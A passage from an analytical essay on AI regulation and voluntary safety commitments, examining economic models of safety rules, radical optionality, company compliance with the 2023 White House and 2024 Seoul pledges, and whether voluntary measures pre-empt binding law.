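| Generalist must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Generalist must reach 0.75, specialist 1.5 | 1.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |

The drop is tiny here, but with an equal split any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 also lowers safety, by as much as a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule backfires however the companies divide the revenue, provided each gets a share. This can happen even if the companies renegotiate. In the paper's worked example, the generalist ends up with about 88% of the revenue and safety still falls to 0.49. A minimum at or above the level the companies would have reached without a rule cannot backfire in this way, though one that is far too high could make them abandon the product.

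In the third row of the table, the regulator requires 0.5 from the generalist and 1 from the specialist. This doubles safety and raises both companies' profits by a third. Both gain because each company bears the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue from it, so without a rule both do too little. They could promise each other to do more, but once the generalist has done its part, the specialist earns more by breaking the promise. The rule makes the promise binding, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation. They also prove that for any split of the revenue, both companies are better off under some pair of minimums slightly above what they would choose without a rule.

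But a stronger rule isn't always better for the companies. If they share the work equally, both gain from a final minimum between 0.5 and 1.5, and they gain most at 1. Above 1.5 they would prefer no rule, and above 2 they would make a loss and give up the product.

The result depends heavily on customers paying for safety. If a precaution protects other people instead, revenue doesn't rise with it, and requiring it just costs the companies money. The result also requires a regulator that can measure safety and punish every violation. Because the model has only one generalist, it can't address the common fear that a regulated company will lose business to an unregulated rival. The public benefits when safety rises, but it isn't a player in the model, and the safety level that is most profitable for the companies may still be too low for the people the product could harm.

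Both results are Pareto improvements for the companies, measured against a world without the pledge or the rule.

### The Porter hypothesis

Models can show that mutual gains are possible, but finding out whether they are common takes evidence. Much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental law. In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules can lead companies to innovate in ways that partly or even more than fully offset the cost of complying. Pollution is often wasted material or energy, so a company that has to look for the waste may save money.

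Economists distinguish two versions of this Porter hypothesis. In the weak version, regulation leads to more innovation of some kind. In the strong version, the innovation more than pays for itself and leaves companies more competitive. Companies gain from the rule only if the strong version is true. Under the weak version alone, a manufacturer may file more patents after a new emissions limit because it is spending heavily on a problem it didn't have before.

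*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the hypothesis to attack the "Regulation Sacrifice", Abiri's term for the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win an AI race. Abiri writes that a meta-analysis of 58 international studies confirms that environmental regulation consistently drives innovation. But the meta-analysis, by Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb, is about the competitiveness of firms and countries, as its title indicates, and in the footnote Abiri describes a finding about productivity. The study may well support the strong version of the hypothesis, but it is the wrong source for a claim about innovation.

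In a 2017 review that Abiri also cites, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato separated the two questions. They concluded that environmental regulation can induce innovation in cleaner technologies and that its effects on competitiveness are generally small. The first finding supports the weak version. The second should reassure people who expect regulation to ruin an industry, but a small effect is not the gain claimed in the strong version. It better fits the low-tradeoff claim that some rules cost companies very little.

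Abiri's best-known example is California's zero-emission vehicle mandate, which Abiri credits with starting the electric vehicle revolution and producing Tesla. Even if the mandate deserves that much credit, it hardly helped the older carmakers, which had to comply and also faced a new competitor that came to be worth more than the next nine carmakers combined. The mandate may have been an excellent policy, but on this evidence it was a Kaldor–Hicks improvement, meaning that the winners gained more than the losers lost.

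Several of Abiri's other examples use a baseline that makes regulation look better than it might against another. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which firms can test new products under supervision, which cut authorisation time by 40% compared with its usual process. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in recent years. Both examples show that efficient regulation was faster than slow regulation, but neither compares it with having no review at all. IBM reports that it cut the time it spends clearing third-party data by 58% after adopting cross-industry standards for recording where data comes from. This is evidence that good governance can benefit a company, but a company that can make such savings on its own may not need a law requiring it to.

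Abiri acknowledges that bad regulation can be expensive. By Abiri's account, the Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs. The Chinese company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed its security. Abiri concludes that how governments regulate matters far more than whether they do. This seems right, and it agrees with both models. It also means that the success of some environmental rules isn't enough to show that an AI rule is good for innovation.

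### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock argue that governments can do a great deal to prepare without hindering AI companies. Their strategy, "radical optionality", is to avoid restrictive rules for now while building up the government's ability to regulate well if it ever has to. They never argue that safety rules will make the companies more inventive, so their case doesn't depend on the Porter hypothesis.

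The argument starts from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years. (Winter and Bullock have in mind a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.)
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to deal with them.
3. A technology with this much military importance will inevitably need some government oversight.
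4. Governments will need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

In a shorter version of the argument for the magazine *AI Frontiers*, Bullock (2026) allows about 15 years and says that even a small chance of transformative AI is enough.

Winter and Bullock aim the third and fourth assumptions at people who would leave AI to the market. They have some sympathy with this group and think governments overregulated nuclear power. But hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, and Winter and Bullock expect a truly transformative AI system to have military uses that could be just as significant. They aim the second assumption at people who want strict rules now. Governments have a poor record of predicting technology. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home audio recording that personal computers made largely obsolete almost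 at once. California's SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model.

Most of the proposed measures would give the government information or experts to interpret it. Developers would report to a federal agency and publish the less sensitive material, and independent auditors would later check whether they followed their own safety plans. The law would protect employees who told the government about a serious danger, even if the company had broken no law. Agencies would share what they learned with each other and with allied governments. Congress would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and more money, and the government would hire more experts than it currently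 needs, perhaps with a "reserve corps" of people from private companies whom it could call on in an emergency.

Winter and Bullock also want detailed voluntary standards for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) from theft. The government could make compliance a condition of federal contracts. Agencies would define which models a law covers, since they can update a definition faster than a legislature. Some rules would apply only after a specified event, such as a model showing a dangerous ability. Congress would override state AI laws only after deciding what federal policy should replace them.

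The claim that all this puts only a negligible burden on companies is most convincing for hiring, government testing and information-sharing between agencies, where taxpayers clearly bear most of the cost. It is also plausible for reporting, if the rule resembles an earlier US proposal that Winter and Bullock say would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Other measures on the list are more demanding, and though their burdens may be small, they aren't all negligible. Winter and Bullock admit that audits are not quite as light a burden as reports. A company that has to meet a security standard to keep its federal contracts may need to spend a good deal on security. Flexible definitions burden smaller companies in particular, because a start-up can't be sure it will stay exempt if an agency can move the threshold. Winter and Bullock recognise this when they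 say that the $100 million threshold in SB 1047 was probably there to reassure start-ups.

### Whether companies should fear a capable regulator

A company also has to consider how the government will use its new abilities. Winter and Bullock describe the worry that regulators will imagine problems to use them on. They reply that an unprepared government may regulate anyway, in a panic, and do it badly.

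Some invented figures illustrate the disagreement. Suppose an unprepared government has a 20% chance of regulating in a crisis, which would cost the industry 10, while a prepared government would regulate more precisely and cost it only 4. If the chance stays at 20%, preparation reduces the industry's expected loss from 2 to 0.8. If having capable regulators raises the chance to 40%, the expected loss is 1.6, still an improvement. The industry is worse off only if the chance rises above 50%. A libertarian critic could reasonably believe that it would, or that prepared regulators would be no gentler than unprepared ones. If so, the policy would leave companies worse off even though it has hardly any direct cost.

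To guard against abuse, Winter and Bullock want elected politicians to oversee the agencies. They add that most of the proposed measures only provide information and staff, which are hard to abuse. They accept that reporting rules could become onerous and that employees might use overly broad whistleblower protections to take trade secrets. Bullock says he can't promise that nobody will abuse the new authorities. But he expects companies to benefit in the long run, because a sudden public demand for regulation would be less damaging if the government knew how to respond. In the podcast conversation *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) discuss a similar danger in Europe's precautionary approach, where governments may adopt rules they lack the expertise to enforce.

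The second objection concerns democratic legitimacy. An agency that skips public consultation can respond to new technology faster, but the public loses a chance to comment. Winter and Bullock agree that governments have to balance speed against public input. They add that failing to prepare could lead to something much less democratic, such as a government takeover of AI development in a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. The strength of this answer depends on how likely such a takeover is.

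Winter and Bullock sympathize most with the objection about concentrated power. A government might use new authority over AI to entrench itself or punish its enemies, and they think something like this happened when the US Department of War threatened Anthropic during a contract dispute. But they can imagine a real emergency in which the same powers would be useful. They say this old problem has no solution, and they don't propose expanding emergency powers. Winter and Bullock would also like governments to use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders. They think skill at testing AI models is a good example of a capacity that protects citizens without making it much easier to oppress them.

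Another objection is that private bodies could do the regulating. Winter and Bullock answer that the leading proposals for private regulation still need a competent public office to license and supervise the regulators. A group of companies might write better safety standards than any government, but it could not force an unwilling company to follow them.

Readers of Bullock's article raised two other difficulties. One argued in a comment that the Supreme Court's decision of 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which lets the president fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, makes it very hard to build an expert staff there. This is a serious problem for a strategy that relies so heavily on competent agencies. Another reader liked separating the task of building the capacity to act from that of deciding when to use it, but thought the second task harder. The strategy's convenience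 for industry also came up in the Future of Life Institute's *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, a podcast interview with Bullock. Any policy that is good for companies will be convenient for them, so convenience is an objection only if the public could have had something better.

### Can supporters of stricter rules back both?

Winter and Bullock want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparing. They reason that the stakes are enormous and that harm to innovation is the only downside large enough to matter.

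This works better for money than for political capital. A government can raise taxes or borrow to expand CAISI without taking anything from a campaign for stricter laws. But legislators have limited time, and party leaders can ask for only so many difficult votes. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. People who want a licensing law need sponsors, committee hearings and votes, often from the same few legislators who take an interest in AI. Unlimited effort on preparation would use up time and political capital that they need, which Winter and Bullock don't take into account.

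The two goals compete only in part. A licensing agency would need expert staff and good information, so a campaign that won those first could make licensing easier later, and one bill could include both. But supporters of stricter rules still have to decide how to divide their effort, and hearing that the goals are compatible in principle doesn't help them much.

Bullock says that radical optionality would be better than the status quo even for people who think it doesn't go far enough. But someone whose preferred law has a fair chance of passing needs a baseline other than the status quo. The original essay's advice to back light measures anyway relies on the poor prospects of just two proposals, the treaty against frontier AI development and a moratorium on building data centres.

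Many proposals lie between a reporting rule and a worldwide ban, such as letting an agency block the release of a model it finds too dangerous. Elsewhere in the essay, Winter and Bullock discuss a stricter proposal, an FDA-style rule under which companies could develop only systems already proven safe. They reject it as bad policy but don't say how likely it is to pass. Supporters of a blocking power therefore can't use the claim about the treaty and the moratorium to decide whether to accept a lighter measure first.

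The essay's other evidence is mixed. Winter and Bullock say that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Senate bill to create a federal testing regime never had a serious chance of becoming law, which suggests poor prospects for anything stricter. But they support federal testing and say that its prospects need to change, so they don't think people should drop a proposal just because Congress is ignoring it. SB 1047 was also more ambitious than the transparency law California later adopted, and it passed the legislature before the governor vetoed it. The Senate proposals of September 2026 need a separate estimate, because a treaty's poor prospects don't show how likely they are to pass.

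Radical optionality might even include a power to block releases. Suppose CAISI gets its money and its experts, tests a new model and discovers that it could help someone build a biological weapon. If the developer wants to release it anyway, an agency with no power to stop the release can only object, or ask Congress to pass a law in time. Winter and Bullock assume that governments need years to build capacity, and the same concern about delay applies to the legal authority to act on what they learn. They would probably object that a blocking power is open to abuse, as the Anthropic dispute suggests. A narrow trigger and a right of appeal to a court could reduce that risk. A blocked release could be very expensive for a company, but the power would cost companies little as long as no model met the trigger. Supporters of stricter rules could ask for the power in the same bill that funds CAISI,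 and so avoid a fight over a second bill.

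## Have AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

A voluntary commitment benefits the public only if companies keep it and would have done less without it. AI companies have kept some of their promises to governments and missed others, and in many cases they have published too little for outsiders to tell whether they did what they promised. It is even harder to know what they would have done without signing.

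### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration, published in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple joined in July 2024.

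The table summarizes the promises. The averages come from the detailed scores in Wang, Huang and colleagues' *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which assessed all 16 signers. "Red-teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team models, with help from outside experts | 3 | 35% |
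| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights from theft | 3 | 17% (23% if Palantir gets credit) |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Publish reports on what models can do, their limits and their proper uses | 7 | 64% |
| Give priority to research on societal risks such as bias | 4 | 55% |
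| Use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change, and educate the public | 3 | 35% |

The administration expected everyone to gain. The public would get safer products and a way to recognise fakes. The companies acknowledged that thorough red-teaming is "essential for building successful products" and for public confidence. They also agreed to treat unreleased model weights as core intellectual property, which they would presumably want to protect anyway. The government got promises it could announce immediately, and it described them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies intended to keep the commitments in effect until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

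The promises about particular models applied only to future models, and at first only to those more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. For the companies that signed in September, they applied to models more powerful than the company's own best. The change was sensible because a company that stayed behind the frontier would never have had to do anything under the first version.

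The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* notes that the announcement contained no means of enforcement. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken public promise as an unfair or deceptive practice. That threat is weaker when the promise is vague. For example, companies promised "generally" to protect children, and it would be hard to prove that any of them had failed.

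### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They looked for evidence in documents each company had published by the end of 2024, such as technical reports, policies and blog posts. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or about 76%. The whole team then discussed the rest. A company's overall score is the share of the 30 indicators it met.

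One indicator measures whether a company's red-teaming covers the five areas to which the signers had promised significant attention: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; the effects of letting models use tools or control physical systems; models' ability to copy themselves; and societal risks such as bias. A company got 1 if it had published evidence of testing in all five areas and 0 otherwise, even if it had covered four. OpenAI and Anthropic got 1, and the other 14 companies got 0. Amazon, for example, had described several rounds of red-teaming on safety, security, privacy, truthfulness and fairness, but the scorers found no evidence that it had tested for self-replication or the effects of tool use. Amazon met 20 of the 30 indicators in total (67%), and meeting this one would have raised its score to 70%.

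The average across all companies was 52%, according to the published abstract. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple was lowest at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Model weight security did worst of the eight commitments, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. (The paper's results section gives 53.3% and 22.9% instead. Most of the difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks for weight security in the detailed scores but is among the eleven zeros elsewhere in the paper.)

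The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish evidence, so the two-month difference can hardly explain the gap. The six July signers that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores. Inflection, the only July signer outside the Forum, scored 37%, no better than the weakest September signers. The type of company therefore seems to matter more than the signing date.

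Some of the scores are also too generous. Eight companies that made no audio or image models still got full marks on the four indicators for labelling what such models produce. Together, those indicators are worth 13 percentage points of a company's overall score.

### What the scores cannot show

A company that kept every promise but published nothing would score close to zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. That slightly understates what the companies promised. In the White House text they also agreed to disclose their red-teaming procedures, so silence on that subject is harder to excuse.

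Companies can most easily defend silence about weight security, because describing their defences in detail could help a thief. They also have strong commercial reasons to protect their weights, so the 17% probably reflects secrecy as well as neglect. But at least one company published something on each of the three indicators. Wang and colleagues infer that the others could disclose more without harming their interests, and call this an opportunity for Pareto improvement.

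Companies can also publish policies that are weak or that they don't follow. Google, Microsoft and Meta each got a point for including AI systems in their bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that all three programmes excluded important problems such as jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). OpenAI got every point for red-teaming, but Transformer also cited a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week, and that staff had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release.

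The scorers also sometimes disagreed with the companies' own accounts. Meta said it had fulfilled its promise to share information by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for this under information sharing because they counted only information beyond what was already public.

The largest gap in the evidence is how companies would have behaved without the commitments. Suppose one company scores 80% and would have scored the same without signing, while another scores 40% but would otherwise have scored 20%. The first has kept its promises better, but only the second company's pledge has benefited the public, and their scores alone wouldn't show this.

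Some signs suggest that the pledge changed little. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they already had a commercial reason to do so. Wang and colleagues suggest that the July signers scored higher because their business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the companies with the best scores may have changed least. But only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, which they did through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) test their models directly. It is less clear that they would have done this without a government asking for cooperation.

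Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after signing, what they did about each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. Nobody required such reports in 2023, so although the scores fairly reflect what companies disclosed, they can't show whether the commitments produced any gain.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies made more specific promises at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, set out in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure and control severe risks from its models. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the framework had to state the thresholds at which the company would consider a risk intolerable. If a company could not keep the risk below its threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model.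 The companies were to publish the thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

The watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) found in February 2025 that most of the sixteen original signers, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every component of the promise. Four more companies had signed by then or did so later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. By December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with a published framework. Of the other eight signers, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and six (01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) had published nothing.

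The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the newest count and covers nine companies up to June 2026. Seven of them had signed at Seoul. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, but Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) had not, more than a year after the deadline.

The Seoul promise is easier to check than most of the White House ones, because a company has either published a framework or it hasn't. Its effect is also a little easier to guess. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed before the summit, so the Seoul promise can't be credited with those three. It may have prompted some of the other nine. The two companies in the index that did not sign, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, have no published framework. This is very weak evidence that signing made a difference, because there are only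 two such companies and both are Chinese, working under different rules.

The frameworks are often weak. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve and found many commitments so vague that outsiders could not tell whether the company had kept them. The median framework scored about 18%, while a company that adopted every leading practice already in use at one of its peers would score 54%. That suggests most companies could improve a good deal by copying each other.

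### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation of a broken Seoul promise concerns Google DeepMind. The signers had promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside bodies such as government safety institutes had helped to test them. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that explains how a company built and tested a model. Google published a six-page card three weeks later and a longer report in late June.

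In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust". They also objected that the first card had no real detail about external testing, and that Google had refused to confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute had taken part.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone "rigorous safety checks", among them tests by the UK institute. This answered one of the lawmakers' questions, but Google did not say when the tests took place. The timing matters because tests done after a release can't inform the decision to release.

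The dispute was partly about when a model counts as deployed. Google had called the March version a "preview" and promised a detailed report once the final version was available. The lawmakers asked it to count a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it. That seems the better definition, because a preview with dangerous abilities could do as much harm as a finished product. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was "not a frontier model". That may well be true, but a promise does less for the public if each company decides when it applies.

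### Promises to stop

The most demanding part of the Seoul commitments is the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company can't control. A company that holds back a model could lose its place in the market, whereas publishing a framework takes some staff time.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. The company also said that the federal government had moved slowly on safety and that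 the strongest safeguards in the old policy might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe the main justification as a collective action problem in which less careful companies might take the lead if Anthropic slowed down and its competitors did not. The leader in Bova and colleagues' race model is in the same position. Williams and Freund also report the argument that a company that must pause when it crosses a threshold has a reason not to admit that it has crossed one.

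Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to see Anthropic's change to its commitment more favourably. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular reports on the overall risk from its models. The old commitment had also been weaker than it looked, because a footnote let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without them. Williams and Freund think being honest about such limits is better than keeping a promise the company won't follow. Still, they say that Anthropic failed to correct people who took the commitment as binding, and they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi says many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word.

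By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute had found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Some of them now say they would stop only if competitors did too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last in the institute's index, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights and let customers add their own safety controls. These are good reasons to be careful with the index's letter grades, but they matter less for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing old and new versions of the companies' frameworks.

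It isn't clear that any of these changes breaks the Seoul commitments, because each company sets its own thresholds and can revise its framework when it likes. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy after the one from February 2026. But the pattern suggests that the chance a company keeps a commitment, *k* in the earlier example, probably falls as the company has to give up more to keep it. The leading developers have mostly kept the promise to publish a framework, which is easier to keep, and weakened the harder promise to stop, which the public would need most in an emergency.

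### The case for voluntary commitments

Defenders of voluntary commitments rarely claim that they are enough. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, welcomed the Seoul commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to Tech Monitor. Defenders argue that voluntary commitments come early and help shape later regulation.

Several people told Transformer that the White House commitments were faster and more flexible than legislation, and that they let policymakers see prototypes of possible policies in action. In 2023 nobody knew what a good safety framework should contain, and a law passed that year might have locked in the wrong requirements. Companies can also follow one set of voluntary practices in several countries, which is harder when each country passes its own law.

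Commitments can also spread good practice. Anthropic says it developed more accurate filters for blocking dangerous content about chemical and biological weapons to comply with its own policy, and that some competitors then built similar ones. This is a company's account of its own behaviour, but it is specific, and it describes a company doing something because it had promised to, which the White House scores can't show. Twelve companies published frameworks within about two years of Anthropic's first, which is fast for a new industry norm, even if many of the documents are poor.

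Finally, a voluntary commitment can become the basis for a law. Williams and Freund write that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. If that is right, the public gets some of the benefit even when companies break their commitments, because the later law still applies to them. Shannon Kellogg, a vice-president at Amazon, similarly called the White House commitments a foundation for work with governments around the world.

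This is a strong argument, but it supports some promises more than others. According to Anthropic, governments have started to require developers to write and publish frameworks. The promise to pause has had less success, and Anthropic now says that pausing requires collective action.

Companies are still signing new commitments. Besides the September 2026 accord, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft have agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles, which took two months to negotiate after a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, 4 December 2026). It is too early to say whether the companies will keep to these principles. If they published a list of what they already do under each one, outsiders could see in a year what had changed.

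## Do voluntary measures make binding law less likely?

A company that expects a law has a reason to take some of the precautions it would require voluntarily, because the people calling for the law may then decide that the rest aren't worth a fight. Economists have worked out when this happens and who gains, mostly by studying pollution. They find that the public can gain more from a company's voluntary effort than from a campaign for the law, but gains very little if the company has no reason to fear the law.

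### Making a campaign not worth its cost

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, treat a campaign for regulation like a new company's entry into a market. In standard economic models, an established company keeps rivals out by making entry unprofitable, for instance by building so much capacity that a newcomer would face a price war. In their model, a polluter instead deters a campaign by making the campaigners better off. Once it has partly cleaned up, a law would bring them only the remaining improvement, which may be worth less than the cost of organising.

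Suppose, for example, that a law would require 10 units of precaution, each worth 1 to the public and costing the company 0.5. A campaign for the law costs the public 3 and has a 60% chance of success. If the company takes no precautions voluntarily, the public's expected gain from campaigning is 0.6 × 10 − 3 = 3, so the public campaigns.

Now suppose the company first takes *v* units of precaution by installing equipment that it won't remove. A successful campaign would add only 10 − *v*, so campaigning is now worth 0.6 × (10 − *v*) − 3. That value falls to zero when *v* is 5, so the company has no reason to do more. The public gets 5 without a campaign instead of an expected 3 with one, and the company pays 2.5 instead of an expected 3. Both gain because nobody pays for a campaign, while expected precaution falls only from 6 units to 5.

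If the campaign's chance of success is *p*, the company has to volunteer 10 − 3/*p* units, or nothing if that figure is negative.

| Campaign's chance | Units volunteered | Public's gain if company waits | Public's gain if it volunteers | Company's cost if it waits | Company's cost if it volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 |
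| 90% | 6.7 | 6 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

If a campaign has less than a 30% chance of getting the law passed, it isn't worth running even against a company that has done nothing, so the company can keep doing nothing. At 40%, the company voluntarily does a quarter of what the law would require. Campaigners who want more from a company therefore have to make the law more likely to pass, even if they would be content without it.

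A company won't always want to volunteer enough to prevent a campaign for a law. If campaigning cost only 1 and had a 50% chance of success, the company would need to volunteer 8 units to prevent it. The company would rather risk the law, because it would then provide only 5 units on average.

Maxwell and colleagues also tested whether companies respond to the threat of regulation, which they measured by membership in conservation groups. Companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat grew. This supports the first half of the theory, but it doesn't show that the cuts prevented any laws.

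The reassuring result depends on the campaigners themselves deciding when to stop. If they judge the voluntary effort correctly, they stop only when it is worth at least as much to them as carrying on. In the earlier example of displacement, by contrast, legislators lost interest in a law that the public still wanted. The campaigners may also not represent the people who bear most of the harm, since a company needs to satisfy only those who could organise against it.

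It also matters that the equipment stays in place. A company can withdraw a pledge much more easily than it can remove a factory's filters. Suppose the campaigners disband, legislators move on to other issues, and a new campaign would have only a 40% chance of success. A company that can reverse its precautions could then cut them from 5 units to 2.5 without provoking another campaign.

### Bargaining under a threat

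Governments often negotiate with companies directly. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli model negotiations in which both sides know that a law may follow if the talks fail. They return to these agreements in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements: Good or Bad News for Environmental Protection?* (1998).

To continue with invented figures, suppose the law would again require 10 units of precaution, but its rigid rules would raise the company's cost to 0.6 per unit, compared with 0.5 for precautions taken in its own way. If the talks fail and the law has a chance *p* of passing, the company expects to pay 6*p*. At 0.5 per unit, it would therefore agree to anything up to 12*p* units. A government that cares only about the public's benefit would accept anything above 10*p* units. Because voluntary precautions are cheaper, there is always some agreement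 that both sides prefer to letting the talks fail.

This is a real win-win, but it may be a very small one. If the law has a 90% chance of passing, the two sides will agree on somewhere between 9 and 10.8 units. If it has a 5% chance, they will agree on about half a unit. Likewise, in Segerson and Miceli's more general model, a mutually beneficial agreement with a single company always exists, and a stronger threat of legislation generally makes it more demanding. A strong enough threat can raise the agreement to the ideal level of protection, but won't necessarily do so.

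Agreement is harder to reach when more companies are involved, because companies that don't sign a pledge still benefit if it prevents a law. Each would therefore prefer to leave the precautions to the others. A company can also weaken the government's position by taking a few cheap precautions before talks begin. Officials then have less reason to press for a law, and the company can negotiate under a weaker threat of one.

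Some later models are less favourable to voluntary agreements. In *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, Glachant (2004) assumes that the agreement isn't legally binding and that the polluter can lobby Congress. The agreement never reaches the ideal level under these assumptions, but it can still do better than the law, because lobbying also affects the law. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad find that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays.

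Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, raises the alternative possibility that a government may offer companies a weak voluntary agreement because political opposition has already made a tax impossible. Someone who later saw a weak agreement and no tax might wrongly conclude that the agreement had prevented the tax.

Böhringer and Rutherford write that voluntary agreements on climate change led several rich countries to suspend plans for taxes on carbon dioxide. This is the clearest example here of governments putting a binding measure aside after industry made promises. But Böhringer and Rutherford also say that governments were increasingly reluctant to impose such measures for fear of harming production and jobs, so some of those taxes might have failed anyway.

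### Experiments on public support

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers can randomly choose who hears about a voluntary measure. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on American voters, environmental activists and government officials. They recruited the activists with help from Audubon, a bird conservation group. The researchers told participants about voluntary programmes in which companies limited their own environmental damage, then measured how much the participants still wanted the government to act.

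Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less keen on strict regulation, even activists and officials, who might be expected to be harder to satisfy than ordinary voters. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined, so an industry that wants to avoid a law has good reason to recruit the companies that would rather leave the work to others.

In 2019, the behavioural scientists David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found a similar effect with a light government measure instead of a company promise. The measure was a "nudge" that would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The alternative was a carbon tax of $40 per ton, which would cut emissions much more.

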